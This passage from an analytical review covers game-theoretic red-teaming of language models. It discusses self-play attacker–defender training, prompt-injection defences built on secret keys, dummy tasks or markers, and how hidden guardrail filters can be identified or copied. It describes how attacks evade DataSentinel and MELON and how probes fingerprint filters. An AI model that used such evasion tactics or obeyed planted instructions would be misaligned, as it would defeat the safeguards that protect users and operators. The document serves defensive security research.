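Tong and colleagues produced the trained attacker with the same learning method they used to build the defence. It did more damage than the simpler attackers, but a different method might find an attack that this one consistently misses, like c in the two-filter example. They also left one of the eight network attacks out of the test because it set off no alerts. No inspection policy could catch that attack, so someone testing the whole system would want to try it first.

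### Newer experiments

In 2026, Lin and colleagues checked a similar method against exact answers in their study of sensors in infrastructure networks. Exact best responses to a mixture are hard to compute in their game, so they used approximate searches to add promising sensor layouts and attack routes to a small game, much as the double oracle algorithm does. On networks small enough to list every strategy, the defender's payoff differed from the exact solution by an average of 0.47% in the simultaneous game and 0.43% in the Stackelberg game. This is encouraging for approximate oracles, but the larger networks, where a defender needs the approximation, had no exact solution to compare with.

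In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) gave an AI hacking agent advice based on the equilibrium of a game with random inspections. The agent's success rate rose from 20.0% to 42.9%, but the experiment had only 44 runs, too few to rule out chance.

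## Red-team language models trained against a changing opponent

A developer can train one language model to attack another. The attacker writes a prompt, the target answers, and a third model, the judge, scores the answer for harm. Reinforcement learning makes the attacker more likely to write prompts like those that led to high scores. If the target never changes, the attacker tends to find something that works and repeat it. *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from earlier work in which 54.7% of an attacker's prompts were about stealing and another 23.1% were about killing.

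This attacker is like the tester who searched against filter A alone and found only attack a. An equilibrium-style search would instead train it against a mixture of defenders, and might find attacks that training against a fixed defender misses. Several groups have tried versions of this with language models, and the evidence that it helps is mixed.

### Policy-space response oracles

The double oracle algorithm adds one best response at a time to a small game. With language models, each strategy is a whole trained network, and nobody can compute an exact best response to one. Lanctot and colleagues therefore proposed policy-space response oracles (PSRO) in 2017, which use reinforcement learning to find an approximate best response. McAleer, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Play PSRO*, describe the method, which for red-teaming works like this:

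1. Start with a population of one attacker and a population of one defender.
2. Play every attacker against every defender and record the average scores in a table.
3. Find the equilibrium of the game in that table, which gives a probability for each attacker and each defender.
4. Train a new attacker against defenders drawn with those probabilities, and a new defender against attackers drawn the same way.
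5. Add both to the populations and return to step 2. Stop when training no longer produces a model that beats the other side's mixture.

Exploitability measures how far a pair of mixtures is from equilibrium. It is the amount the attacker could gain by switching to its best response, plus the amount the defender could gain by switching to its own. Write *u*(*A*, *D*) for the attacker's average score when the attacker uses mixture *A* and the defender uses *D*. In a zero-sum game, the two gains are

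attacker's gain = max *u*(*a*, *D*) − *u*(*A*, *D*), over all attackers *a*

defender's gain = *u*(*A*, *D*) − min *u*(*A*, *d*), over all defenders *d*

The middle term cancels when we add them, so exploitability is max *u*(*a*, *D*) − min *u*(*A*, *d*). This is the gap between the double oracle algorithm's upper and lower limits on the value of the game. In the example with filters A and B, the gap was 0.8 in the first two rounds, 0.1 in the third and zero in the fourth.

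In practice, researchers have to use the best models they managed to train in place of the exact maximum and minimum. Apart from sampling error, they can therefore underestimate exploitability but not overestimate it.

PSRO can also need many rounds. McAleer and colleagues describe a six-option version of rock–paper–scissors in which the equilibrium uses all six options equally, so PSRO has to add every one. Until it finishes, the current mixture can be arbitrarily exploitable, and another round can make it more so. A tester who stops early can't assume the latest mixture is the best so far.

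### The Red Teaming Game

Ma and colleagues appear to have been the first to apply PSRO to red-teaming language models. The attacker, defender and judge models each had 3 billion parameters, and each dialogue lasted three rounds. The first message came from a dataset of human-written attacks, and the attacker generated the next two in response to the defender's replies. The judge gave harmful replies a positive toxicity score and safe replies a negative one. The attacker's reward was this score plus a bonus for variety, and the defender's reward was the negative of the attacker's. Training each new best response took about 20,000 dialogues.

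Over 15 iterations, exploitability fell from 6.2 to about 0.8, in units of the judge's score. The final attacker succeeded against the final defender about 10% of the time. It succeeded against the untrained defender about 70% of the time, up from 40% for the untrained attacker.

For comparison, Ma and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender and a defender against a fixed attacker. They then paired these with the population-trained models:

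| Attacker | Defender | Average toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Trained against a fixed defender | Fixed | +10.02 |
| Trained against a fixed defender | Trained with a population | −6.90 |
| Fixed | Trained against a fixed attacker | −9.65 |
| Trained with a population | Trained against a fixed attacker | +7.43 |

Both models trained against fixed opponents did very well against the kind of opponent they had trained against and badly against a new one. A tester who saw only the +10.02 result would have greatly overestimated the attacker.

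The table is weaker evidence that population training produces better attackers, because it doesn't compare the two attackers against the same defender. The population-trained attackers also failed about 90% of the time against the final defenders, so the −6.90 may mostly reflect a strong defender.

Tests on eight open models give a fairer comparison, because none of the attackers had trained against them. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded against four of these models in the third round of dialogue.

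| Target | Attacker before reinforcement learning | Trained against a fixed defender | Population, iteration 5 | Population, iteration 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat 3.5 (7B) | 28 | 19 | 34 | 56 |
| Zephyr (7B) | 31 | 24 | 23 | 56 |
| Mistral (7B) | 16 | 10 | 9 | 28 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 0 | 3 | 3 | 13 |

The attacker from iteration 12 beat the one trained against a fixed defender on all eight models. Training against a fixed defender made the attacker worse than its starting point on four of them. But the attacker from iteration 5 did better than the fixed-defender attacker on only three models, worse on four and the same on one. The benefit therefore seems to require a long search, and PSRO uses much more computation than a single training run. Ma and colleagues also picked these two attackers out of a larger population, which may make the method look better than it is.

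### Self-RedTeam and MAGIC

Two later methods avoid the cost of keeping whole populations by training only the current attacker and defender. The first, Self-RedTeam, appeared in June 2025. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, describe a single model that plays both sides:

1. The model receives a plain request, which may be harmful or harmless, and rewrites it as an attack after reasoning in private.
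2. The same model, now acting as the defender, sees only the rewritten request and answers it.
3. A judge decides whether the rewritten request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful, and whether the answer was a refusal.
4. The defender earns a reward for giving safe answers, refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The attacker earns the opposite, plus a reward for keeping the intent of the original request. Training then updates the model on both roles.

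The harmless requests are there so that the defender can't win by refusing everything.

In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) use separate models for the attacker and defender because, they argue, the two roles pull shared parameters in opposite directions. Their base model often refused to write attacks, so they first trained the attacker on examples of 20 rewriting styles. They then alternated between training the defender and training the attacker, switching every 15 steps and keeping the other model frozen.

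Both papers prove a theorem about the end point of this process. Liu and colleagues show that a defender at equilibrium answers every prompt safely. They assume that an unsafe answer scores −1, a safe one scores at least 0, and the defender can always refuse. If the equilibrium defender answered some prompt unsafely, an attacker could send that prompt every time, so the equilibrium score would be −1. But the defender could then raise the score to at least 0 by refusing everything, which contradicts the definition of an equilibrium, where neither side can gain by switching.

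This proof assumes that the defender gives one fixed answer to each prompt, but a chatbot normally samples its answers. Wen and colleagues point out that for a random defender, the theorem guarantees only a safe average score. An equilibrium defender must do its best against the prompts that the attacker sends, but on other prompts it only has to do well enough that the attacker has no reason to switch to them. It might answer one of those prompts harmfully 10% of the time and offset this with good answers the rest of the time. Someone who sent that prompt ten times would have about a 65% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

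Wen and colleagues therefore use a stricter concept, the subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the defender must respond as well as possible to each prompt separately. Any answer the defender might give must then score at least as high as a refusal, so every possible answer is safe and the attacker gains nothing from repeated attempts.

Neither theorem shows that training will reach the equilibrium. Training the two sides in turn can cycle, as it did with the two filters, although small updates may make this less likely than full best responses do. The theorems are also of little use to a tester who wants a strong attacker, because every attack fails at the equilibrium they describe.

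### Did the changing opponent make the difference?

Liu and colleagues compared self-play with training an attacker against a fixed defender. When they sorted the attacks into 35 tactics, the fixed-defender attacker used a single tactic 86.3% of the time, while the self-play attacker used no tactic more than 30% of the time. This is good evidence that the self-play attacks were more varied, but Wen and colleagues note that varied attacks can still be weak.

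The results for defenders are easier to interpret. WildJailbreak is a set of test prompts that use jailbreak tactics collected from real conversations. Against a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, these prompts succeeded 74.2% of the time before training, 50.5% after training on a fixed set of attacks, and 37.2% after self-play. Prompts from another set, which instruct the model to play a character with no rules, succeeded about equally often after either kind of training (10.4% for fixed attacks and 10.6% for self-play).

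MAGIC lowered the attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 70.1% to 19.8% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, compared with 44.2% for Self-RedTeam. When Wen and colleagues trained a defender against a frozen attacker, the rate was even lower, at 12.7%. But that defender complied with only 81.2% of the harmless prompts in one test, compared with 94.5% for MAGIC. Letting the attacker learn therefore seems to have given a better balance between safety and helpfulness, but not a model that was harder to jailbreak than the one trained against a frozen attacker.

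Training against a fixed opponent doesn't always produce an attacker that works only on that opponent. The strongest evidence of this comes from Microsoft, where Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026, *Learning to Attack and Defend*) trained a 14-billion-parameter attacker against a single frozen defender, GPT-4.1, in conversations of up to five turns. The attacker succeeded on 90% to 91% of target requests against GPT-4.1 and on 82% to 93% against three models it hadn't been trained against.

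The choice of defender may explain why this attacker did so much better on new models than the one Ma and colleagues trained against a fixed opponent. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that attacks transferred better when the attacker trained against a relatively strong defender. GPT-4.1 is probably harder to fool than the small open models in their transfer tests, while Ma and colleagues' defender had only 3 billion parameters. An attacker trained against a weak defender may learn to exploit quirks that other models don't share. If so, a tester with a limited budget might do better to train against one strong model than against a population of weak ones, but none of these studies compared the two directly.

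Training against a changing opponent also doesn't guarantee varied attacks. When Bullwinkel and colleagues trained attacker and defender together, the attacks still narrowed to a few ways of framing a request. They tried two techniques that keep the attacker's choice of words more random, and neither solved the problem. They suggest rewarding new strategies directly or training against a diverse pool of defenders.

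OpenAI has used such a pool on a much larger scale. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, trained an attacker against many defenders that were learning at the same time, with about as much computing power as some of the company's largest reinforcement learning runs. The attacker mainly learned to write prompt injections, such as a false search result that tells an AI agent to leak data. On scenarios from a public prompt-injection contest, it succeeded in more cases than human red-teamers or GPT-5.5 did. This shows that the whole method works well, but not how much the changing defenders contributed, because GPT-Red also had a lot of computing power and a wide range of practice tasks.

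### Attacks outside the search

Even if training reaches an equilibrium, the result covers only the strategies that the two sides could find, and other attacks may still work. X-Teaming, an attack in which AI agents plan a conversation over several turns, succeeded on 76% to 88% of requests against three Qwen models before Self-RedTeam training and on 62% to 80% afterwards. In Wen and colleagues' tests, which counted an attack on a request as successful if any of ten strategies worked, MAGIC reduced the success rate from 94.9% to 85.4%.

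Wen and colleagues describe their attacker and defender as gradually settling into an equilibrium. By then, their attacker had largely run out of ways to improve, but a different attacker could still break the defender on most requests. A tester whose search stalls should therefore try another kind of attack rather than conclude that the defender is safe.

### Errors in the judge

Every score in these games comes from a learned model that can be wrong. Ma and colleagues' judge gave a toxicity score of 15 to two harmless news headlines about Donald Trump, one of them about a trade deal with China, which a widely used toxicity detector did not flag. For comparison, the +10.02 in their results counted as a clear win for the attacker. An attacker that learns to trigger such errors can raise its score without finding any real weakness. When Ma and colleagues trained a judge on 30,000 examples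 instead of 300,000, the game became less stable and the attacks more repetitive.

Defenders can benefit from the judge's errors too. Wen and colleagues used the same judge, Qwen3Guard, for training and for most of their safety tests, but ran some tests with GPT-4o as the judge. Both sets of tests included plain harmful requests from a benchmark called HarmBench:

| Model (7B) | Harmful answers, judged by Qwen3Guard | Harmful answers, judged by GPT-4o |
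|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen | 25.0% | 25.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 4.7% | 19.4% |
| MAGIC | 1.9% | 13.4% |

The judges disagree sharply on the trained models, though they agree closely on the original one. Part of the gap could come from other differences between the two test set-ups. Self-RedTeam shows a similar gap even though its training normally used a different judge, WildGuard, so the defenders may have learned a style of answer that safety classifiers generally accept too readily. MAGIC's improvement appears under both judges but is much smaller under GPT-4o.

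Liu and colleagues checked for this problem by training a model with Qwen3Guard and testing it with WildGuard. They still found improvements, and self-play also helped in tests with other judges. The gains are therefore unlikely to come entirely from exploiting one judge's errors, but they could still come from errors that several judges share.

### The best attack on one particular defence

An equilibrium attacker does as well as possible in the worst case, when the defender also plays as well as possible. A company's deployed defence may be much weaker. In the two-filter example, the equilibrium attacker always sends c. If the company always uses filter A, a tester who ran only that attacker would report a 60% success rate and miss attack a, which succeeds 90% of the time.

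Ma and colleagues make the same point about their own method. They call the equilibrium a defensive concept and say that exploitative strategies often suffice against a specific model, so they tested individual attackers from the population on the open models instead of drawing from the equilibrium mixture.

A population is still useful for finding a best response. The tester can run every attacker in it against the deployed system, then train the best one further on that system. In the example, the tester would also try a and b, which are in the population even though the equilibrium uses only c.

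GPT-Red does something similar within a single model. It can try an attack on the target, read the result and revise the attack before submitting a final version. Wallace and colleagues say that training against many defenders teaches the attacker to probe each model for its particular weaknesses. They also tested feedback separately, using an attacker with no special red-team training. With the same number of queries, repeatedly revising one attack worked better than making independent attempts, and the advantage grew with more queries.

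This search depends heavily on access. GPT-Red sometimes receives a record of everything the defender did after reading the attack, and often the probabilities of the defender's words as well. An outsider with one-bit feedback would have much less information, especially if the operator drew a new safeguard at random for every request.

Ma, Liu, Wen, Bullwinkel and their colleagues did not report testing their trained attackers against a defender that was both random and hidden. Ma and colleagues came closest during training, when they drew a defender from the mixture for each dialogue and kept it for all three rounds. This is like a safeguard that the operator redraws once per session, and the attacker could use the early replies to work out which defender it faced. But the final tests used fixed models. Liu, Wen and their colleagues ran their main safety tests at temperature 0, which removes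 most of the ordinary randomness in a model's answers.

Wen and colleagues compared MAGIC with one random safeguard, SmoothLLM, which they attacked with standard methods. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, SmoothLLM cut the success rate of GCG from 43.9% to 20.0%, but the success rate of AutoDAN, which evolves fluent prompts, rose from 47.8% to 62.2%. In a direct test of equilibrium-style search, researchers would hide several safeguards behind one interface and draw among them with undisclosed probabilities. They would give the same number of queries to three attackers: one trained on a single safeguard, one trained on a mixture, and one that starts with no training and learns only from the system's responses.

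## Prompt-injection defences that depend on a secret

An AI assistant that summarises an email receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the email as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably tell which parts to obey. Prompt injection exploits this by planting instructions in the email. However, the attacker usually has to write them without seeing the rest of the prompt. Several defences therefore add a random key, a hidden second task or an unpredictable marker to the prompt, in the hope that an attacker who doesn't know this secret can't get past them.

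But the attacker may not need to know the secret, because the planted text is an instruction to a model that often has the secret in its context.

### A key the model has to repeat

In known-answer detection, a separate detector model checks each piece of untrusted text before the assistant reads it. The detector's prompt contains a random key and an instruction to repeat the key and ignore the text that follows. If the detector's answer doesn't contain the key, the system treats this as a sign that the detector followed an instruction planted in the text, and rejects the text.

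In *DataSentinel*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025) trained the detector to be unusually easy to hijack, so that planted instructions would almost always stop it from repeating the key. In each of three rounds, they searched for text that would hijack the assistant but still let the detector repeat the key, then retrained the detector to fail to repeat the key when it read such text and to repeat it when the text was clean. As in the attacker–defender training in the previous section, each side responded only to the other's latest move.

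Liu and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows everything except the seven-character key, in line with Kerckhoffs's principle. Data Sentinel missed at most 7% of existing attacks and almost never rejected clean text. Their adaptive attack optimised the planted text against a new stand-in key at each step, which applies expectation over transformation to keys. Data Sentinel still missed at most 6% of adaptive attacks, except when the assistant's real task was sentiment analysis. It missed 87% when the real and planted tasks were both sentiment analysis. In that case the attacker can change the assistant's answer by altering the data, without an instruction that would distract the detector.

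Two of their other adaptive attacks used conditional instructions, which tell a model to do one thing in the detector's prompt and another in the assistant's. Data Sentinel caught both. But Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM*, worded a conditional instruction differently and got the detector to output the correct key 94% of the time across 500 random keys. The attacker never learned any of the keys. Each key was in the detector's prompt, and the detector's training had made it more likely to follow planted instructions.

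For six of the seven planted tasks that Choudhary and colleagues tried, Data Sentinel detected only about 1% to 13% of these attacks. It detected 53.5% for summarisation, the task in its training data. Training made the detector only about 1% better on existing attacks and up to 88% worse on the new one. The new attack also took little effort, since they wrote it by hand and needed to know only the wording of the detector's instruction. A tester who stopped after the first two conditional instructions would have wrongly concluded that this kind of attack doesn't work.

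Nasr and colleagues also broke Data Sentinel, using an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. The attacker switched the assistant between sentiment analysis and spam detection, and the assistant did the planted task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence. However, the attacker's reward depended partly on how likely the detector was to output the key, which can't be computed without knowing the key. The result therefore shows that some text beats the detector, but not that someone without the key could find it. The handwritten attack is better evidence that they could.

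### A second run with a dummy task

*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) protects AI agents that use tools, for example to send email or make payments. It runs the agent twice on the same retrieved text, once with the user's request and once with a dummy task that requires no tools, such as writing a summary. If the agent tries to send the same email in both runs, the instruction probably came from the retrieved text and not from the user, so MELON stops the agent. It compares short descriptions of the tool calls because the wording may differ between runs. It also keeps a record of earlier calls from the dummy run, because the agent may carry out a planted instruction sooner in that run.

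On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, MELON cut the average success rate of four fixed attack templates against GPT-4o from 16.06% to 0.24%. It also doubled the number of model calls and, when there was no attack, reduced the share of tasks that the agent completed from 80% to 68%. It stopped the agent on 9.28% of harmless tasks, and in all of these the user had asked the agent to follow instructions from an outside source.

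The exact dummy task seems to matter little against fixed attacks. Zhu and colleagues published their dummy task and tested four alternatives. The strongest attack template succeeded 0.95% to 1.43% of the time across the five tasks, but it wasn't designed to behave differently in the two runs.

They also suggest using several dummy tasks and averaging the similarity scores. If an attack has an expected similarity of 0.7 and the threshold is 0.5, then by Hoeffding's inequality the chance of missing it with *n* independent dummy tasks is at most

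e^(−2*n*(0.7 − 0.5)²),

or about 0.03% for *n* = 100. But the expected similarity depends on the attack. If the planted text takes effect only when the agent is working on the user's real request, the expected similarity might fall to 0.3. By the same inequality, 100 dummy tasks would then catch it at most 0.03% of the time. As with SmoothLLM's vote, averaging would then help the attacker.

MELON also can't catch attacks that don't use tools. Of 66 attacks that got past it in one set of tests, 73% succeeded through the agent's written answer, for example by persuading the user to buy something expensive.

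### Markers the attacker can't predict

*Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024) describes a simpler approach, in which the system puts a marker before and after the untrusted text and tells the model not to obey anything in between. Another version also inserts a marker throughout the text. If the markers are always the same, an attacker who learns them can put a false end marker in the planted text, so that whatever follows it appears to be outside the untrusted section.

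Polymorphic prompt assembling tries to prevent this by drawing a new pair of markers from a list for each request. Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025), in *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack*, consider an attacker who knows the list of *n* pairs and guesses one. A correct guess always succeeds, and a wrong guess still succeeds with average probability *p*. The attacker's overall chance is then

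*P* = 1/*n* + ((*n* − 1)/*n*) × *p*.

With 100 pairs and *p* = 5%, *P* is 5.95%. With 1,000 pairs and *p* = 1%, *P* is 1.1%. Most of that drop comes from the lower *p*, since 1,000 pairs with *p* = 5% would give 5.1%. *P* can't fall below *p*, however long the list is.

These chances are for a single attempt. Over 20 independent attempts, 5.95% becomes 71% and 1.1% becomes 20%.

The value of *p* depends on the attack as well as the markers, although the formula treats it as a property of the markers alone. Wang and colleagues tested the defence with 1,200 fixed attack texts, which succeeded 1.83% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 8.17% on Llama-3.3-70B. On Llama, role-playing attacks succeeded 33.4% of the time, and an attacker would naturally choose those. If a search found text that worked whatever the markers were, *p* would be close to 1 and the length of the list would make no difference. Wang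 and colleagues left adaptive attacks to future work.

It is also unclear whether markers work because they are unpredictable. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested markers inserted into emails every eight characters. It found that they helped mainly by splitting the attack's words into unusual pieces, which made the model less likely to recognise the words as instructions. A marker that the attacker knows would split the words too.

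### Fixed templates and adaptive search

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences using gradient-based optimisation, reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search run by a language model, and a competition with more than 500 human participants.

They used the evolutionary search against the defences they tested on AgentDojo. At each step, one language model wrote eight new versions of the planted text, based on earlier attempts and the agent's responses to them. Another model scored them from 1 to 10, so the search could make progress even when every attempt had failed. The search could use up to 800 queries per scenario. The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which the search and a fixed template from the benchmark each succeeded.

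| Model | No defence: template | No defence: search | Spotlighting: template | Spotlighting: search | MELON: template | MELON: search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | 100 | 28 | 99 | 0 | 89 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0 | 75 | 0 | 47 | 0 | 71 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 35 | 100 | 28 | 99 | 23 | 95 |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5 | 96 | 1 | 99 | 0 | 84 |

Spotlighting's success against the fixed template was mostly due to the model. The template's 1% success rate was on MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama trained to resist prompt injection, where it succeeded only 5% of the time even without Spotlighting. On Gemini and ordinary Llama, Spotlighting barely changed even the template's success rate.

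On GPT-5 Mini, the template failed every time, with or without a defence, so a tester using only the template would have learned nothing about either defence. The search succeeded in 75% of scenarios without a defence and 47% with Spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would also produce high success rates on this model. Even so, the drop suggests that simple markers can slow an adaptive attacker on some models.

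### What hiding MELON's design achieved

The 95% success rate against MELON on Llama comes from a search that was given MELON's full paper and code. It soon found conditional instructions that had different effects in the two runs. When Nasr and colleagues ran the search without any information about the defence, it still succeeded in 76% of scenarios, because some of its texts happened to trigger tool calls only in the run with the user's real request.

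Keeping MELON's dummy task secret probably adds much less protection than the 19-point difference suggests. The uninformed search used no information about any part of the defence, whereas a defender who follows Kerckhoffs's principle would hide only the dummy task. An attacker who knows the rest of the design can write text that takes effect only during the user's real task, without knowing the dummy task.

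The estimate is also imprecise. Each test had 80 scenarios, so with sampling error alone, the true difference could be anywhere from about 8 to 30 points. Nasr and colleagues say that results also vary a lot between runs of the search.

Secrecy might matter more to an attacker with fewer attempts. Both searches could learn from up to 800 queries, so the uninformed search had time to find a weakness by luck. In the scenarios where the informed search succeeded, it needed a median of 13 queries for its first success, about the same as the 14 it needed with no defence. A better test would give the attacker the design, hide only the dummy task, and compare success rates after 10, 100 and 800 queries.

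### Many people against one automated search

The human participants competed for $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, but Nasr and colleagues did not tell them which defences were in place. Of the 29 scenarios that both the participants and the automated search attempted, the search succeeded in 69% and the participants collectively succeeded in all.

A scenario counts towards the 100% if any participant broke it, so the figure pools many people's attempts. Three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. The search also had only one run at each scenario. The result is a good reason to recruit many testers, but it doesn't show that a typical tester is better than the search.

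The competition also shows how well MELON works against attackers who don't know about it. In one task on Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. On GPT-5 with low reasoning effort, 1.9% succeeded without it and 2.4% with it. MELON can make attempts much less likely to succeed on some models, but participants still produced 69 successful attacks against it.

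### Filtering the output

Some defences try to protect a secret rather than use one to catch attackers. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three credentials in a chatbot's system prompt, which holds the developer's instructions. Another language model then tried to extract them, sending ten attacks per round and revising the most successful ones. In April 2026 they reported results from more than 20,000 attacks on nine configurations, including one with no defence. The table shows when the chatbot first had a severe leak, normally by revealing all three credentials in one answer.

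| Defence | First severe leak |
|---|---|
| Screening the user's input | Round 39 |
| Security rules in the prompt | Round 49 |
| Delimiters around the user's input | Round 84 |
| Ranking the developer's instructions above the user's | Round 247 |
| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | Round 277 |
| Filtering the output | None in 500 rounds |
| All of these combined | None in 500 rounds |

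Short tests were misleading here too. With security rules at both ends of the prompt, the worst leak after 25 rounds scored 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. By round 277, the worst score was 0.95.

The output filter is ordinary program code that blocks any answer containing part of the system prompt. Deep and colleagues ran the filter alone and the full combination three times each, with 5,000 attacks per run, and recorded no leaks. (They give the total as 15,000 attacks, although six such runs would make 30,000.)

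This result is weaker than it looks. The filter blocked answers that contained the secrets word for word, and their scoring counted only word-for-word leaks, so a score of zero was almost guaranteed. An encoded or reworded secret could have got past both, as they acknowledge. The attacker was also unlikely to find such a leak, since it would have received no credit for one.

Only the output filter had no recorded leaks, but the other defences did better in combination than their individual results suggest. With all of them active and the output filter off, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked fragments of the prompt, and none leaked a whole credential.

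The experiment also provides little evidence about protecting an agent from hijacking. If planted text makes an agent delete a file or send money, the agent's answer needn't contain any of the system prompt, so this filter would have nothing to block. Deep and colleagues, most of whom work for a company that sells this kind of testing, also recommend keeping credentials out of prompts. That is safer than filtering, because the model can't reveal a credential it never receives.

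### Changing the secret often

A secret may still be worth having if the system can change it often with little extra computation. Dorzhiev and Liu (2026) tested this in *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling* by generating a new pair of markers for every request instead of drawing from a fixed list. On Llama-3.3-70B, one attack combining disguised spelling with urgent language succeeded 88% of the time against the fixed list and 38% against the new markers. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, its success rate fell from 45% to 38%, which could be due to chance. Generating the markers added negligible computation.

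However, the improvement on Llama probably didn't come from changing the markers more often. The attack used a fixed text, and no markers leaked in any of those runs, so the attacker had no old markers to reuse. The new markers also differed in format from those on the list, and Wang and colleagues had already found that longer markers with explicit labels work better. To separate the two effects, a tester could use one marker pair in the new format for every request and see whether the attack's success rate rises.

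Changing the secret does help against an attacker who learns it from one request and uses it in another. When Dorzhiev and Liu used an attack that asked the model to repeat its markers, the model did so every time, whether the markers came from a fixed list or were newly generated for each request. The attacker could use a leaked marker in later requests only if it came from the fixed list.

Changing the secret gives no protection if the model can read the new one and act on it within the same request. Data Sentinel's detector revealed 94% of its keys even though each test used a different one. Changing the secret also doesn't stop an attack that works whatever the secret is.

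New markers may still be worth using, since they add almost no overhead and didn't reduce the quality of answers to 100 harmless requests. But the operator shouldn't treat them as a reason to give the agent access to more sensitive tools. MELON is harder to justify, because it doubles the number of model calls and stops some legitimate tasks. It may be worthwhile for an agent that handles payments if attackers get few attempts and little feedback.

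Zhu and colleagues assume that the attacker can't see the agent's inputs or outputs, which would rule out a long search on the victim's own system. But if the agent is a public product, the attacker can open an account and practise there. Changing the dummy task for each request would not prevent this, because the attacker could look for text that works with many dummy tasks. A tester could measure the risk by searching on one account and then trying the best text once on another. The tester could do this first with a fixed secret and then with one that changes for every request.

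## Finding out which hidden filter guards a system

An operator can change a marker or a dummy task with every request, but usually keeps the same filter for much longer. How long the filter stays hidden depends on how many requests an outsider can send and how much each reply reveals about it.

### Recognising an open filter

Many developers download an open filter, such as Llama Guard or WildGuard, instead of building their own. *Peering Behind the Shield* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced AP-Test, which tests whether a chatbot uses a particular open filter. The tester has a private copy of the candidate filter, but can only send prompts to the chatbot and read its replies.

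For each of 50 harmless questions, the tester uses the candidate filter's gradients to search for a string of 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) that makes the candidate flag the question as unsafe. The search also penalises strings that a separate hate-speech detector rates as suspicious. This produces harmless prompts that the candidate blocks but other filters usually let through.

The tester then sends these prompts to the chatbot and counts the refusals. If the chatbot refuses a share *r* of them, and the candidate alone blocks a share *r*ₜ, the match score is

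(min(*r*, *r*ₜ) / *r*ₜ)².

AP-Test reports that the candidate is present if the score is above 0.5.

Yang and colleagues tried AP-Test with WildGuard and three versions of Llama Guard as candidates. The chatbots ran on Llama 3.1 or GPT-4o and had one of ten filters or none. AP-Test was right every time, whether the filter checked the user's prompts or the chatbot's answers. It was also right on 36 chatbots covering every combination of six input and six output settings. Testing for one candidate in one position takes 50 prompts, so testing for all four in both positions takes 400.

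Retraining an open filter may not disguise it. Two filters that other developers made from Llama Guard scored 1.00 and 0.81 on the test for the original. But the margin was sometimes narrow. A chatbot that used Llama Guard 3 on its answers scored 0.44 on the test for Llama Guard 2. AP-Test doesn't cover rule-based filters or a company's private filter, which Yang and colleagues consider harder to identify.

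These tests all used fixed filters. If an operator instead chose between WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 at random for each request, with equal odds, the prompts for either filter would reach it only about half the time. *r* would then be about half of *r*ₜ and the match score about 0.25, so AP-Test would report that neither filter was present. But a tester could see from the refusal rates that each filter was handling about half the requests. If the operator chose a filter at random once per account, the 50 prompts would identify that account's filter, and the tester would need more accounts to find the other one.

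### Copying a private filter

A tester who can't download the filter can try to train a copy. Yao, Xia and colleagues tried this with ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the copy (*Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack*, 2025).

In each round, the copy answers a batch of prompts that include jailbreaks or prompt injections. The commercial chatbot grades the answers from 0 to 6, and the method uses these grades to train the copy by reinforcement learning. It then writes new prompts based on those where the copy and the original differ most, so that later rounds concentrate on the copy's mistakes. Yao and colleagues trained for up to 600 rounds and reported a cost of under $85, but they didn't give the total number of queries.

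They report that the copies matched the originals' rules at a rate above 0.92, but this figure comes from a multiple-choice test of ethical and philosophical values. Two systems could give the same answers on such a test and still block different requests. The harmfulness of their answers is a more relevant comparison. The table shows the average score Llama Guard gave those answers, where lower is safer.

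| System | Jailbreaks: original | Jailbreaks: copy | Injections: original | Injections: copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.025 | 0.201 | 0.164 | 0.219 |
| DeepSeek | 0.114 | 0.277 | 0.151 | 0.239 |
| Qwen3 | 0.054 | 0.294 | 0.213 | 0.253 |

On jailbreaks, the copy of ChatGPT scored eight times as high as ChatGPT. The copies were closer to the originals on prompt injections, but still worse on all three systems.

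It is also unclear what the copies learned. They were trained on the chatbot's assessments of answers, which might differ from the decisions of a separate filter that blocks requests. The copies may therefore have learned the refusals trained into the model and little about any filter around it. Yao and colleagues did not measure whether an attack that beats the copy also beats the original, which is mainly what a red-teamer would want to know. I would not conclude from this study that $85 buys a useful copy of a commercial filter.

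Yao and colleagues suggest that operators should change their filtering rules over time, so that any copy of them goes out of date. This is a slow form of redrawing. It should make copying harder, but the operator then has to test each new version.

### Attacking a pipeline in stages

Operators often put one filter before the model and another after it. An attack then has to get past the input filter, the model's own refusals and the output filter, and it matters a great deal whether the attacker can tell which one stopped a request.

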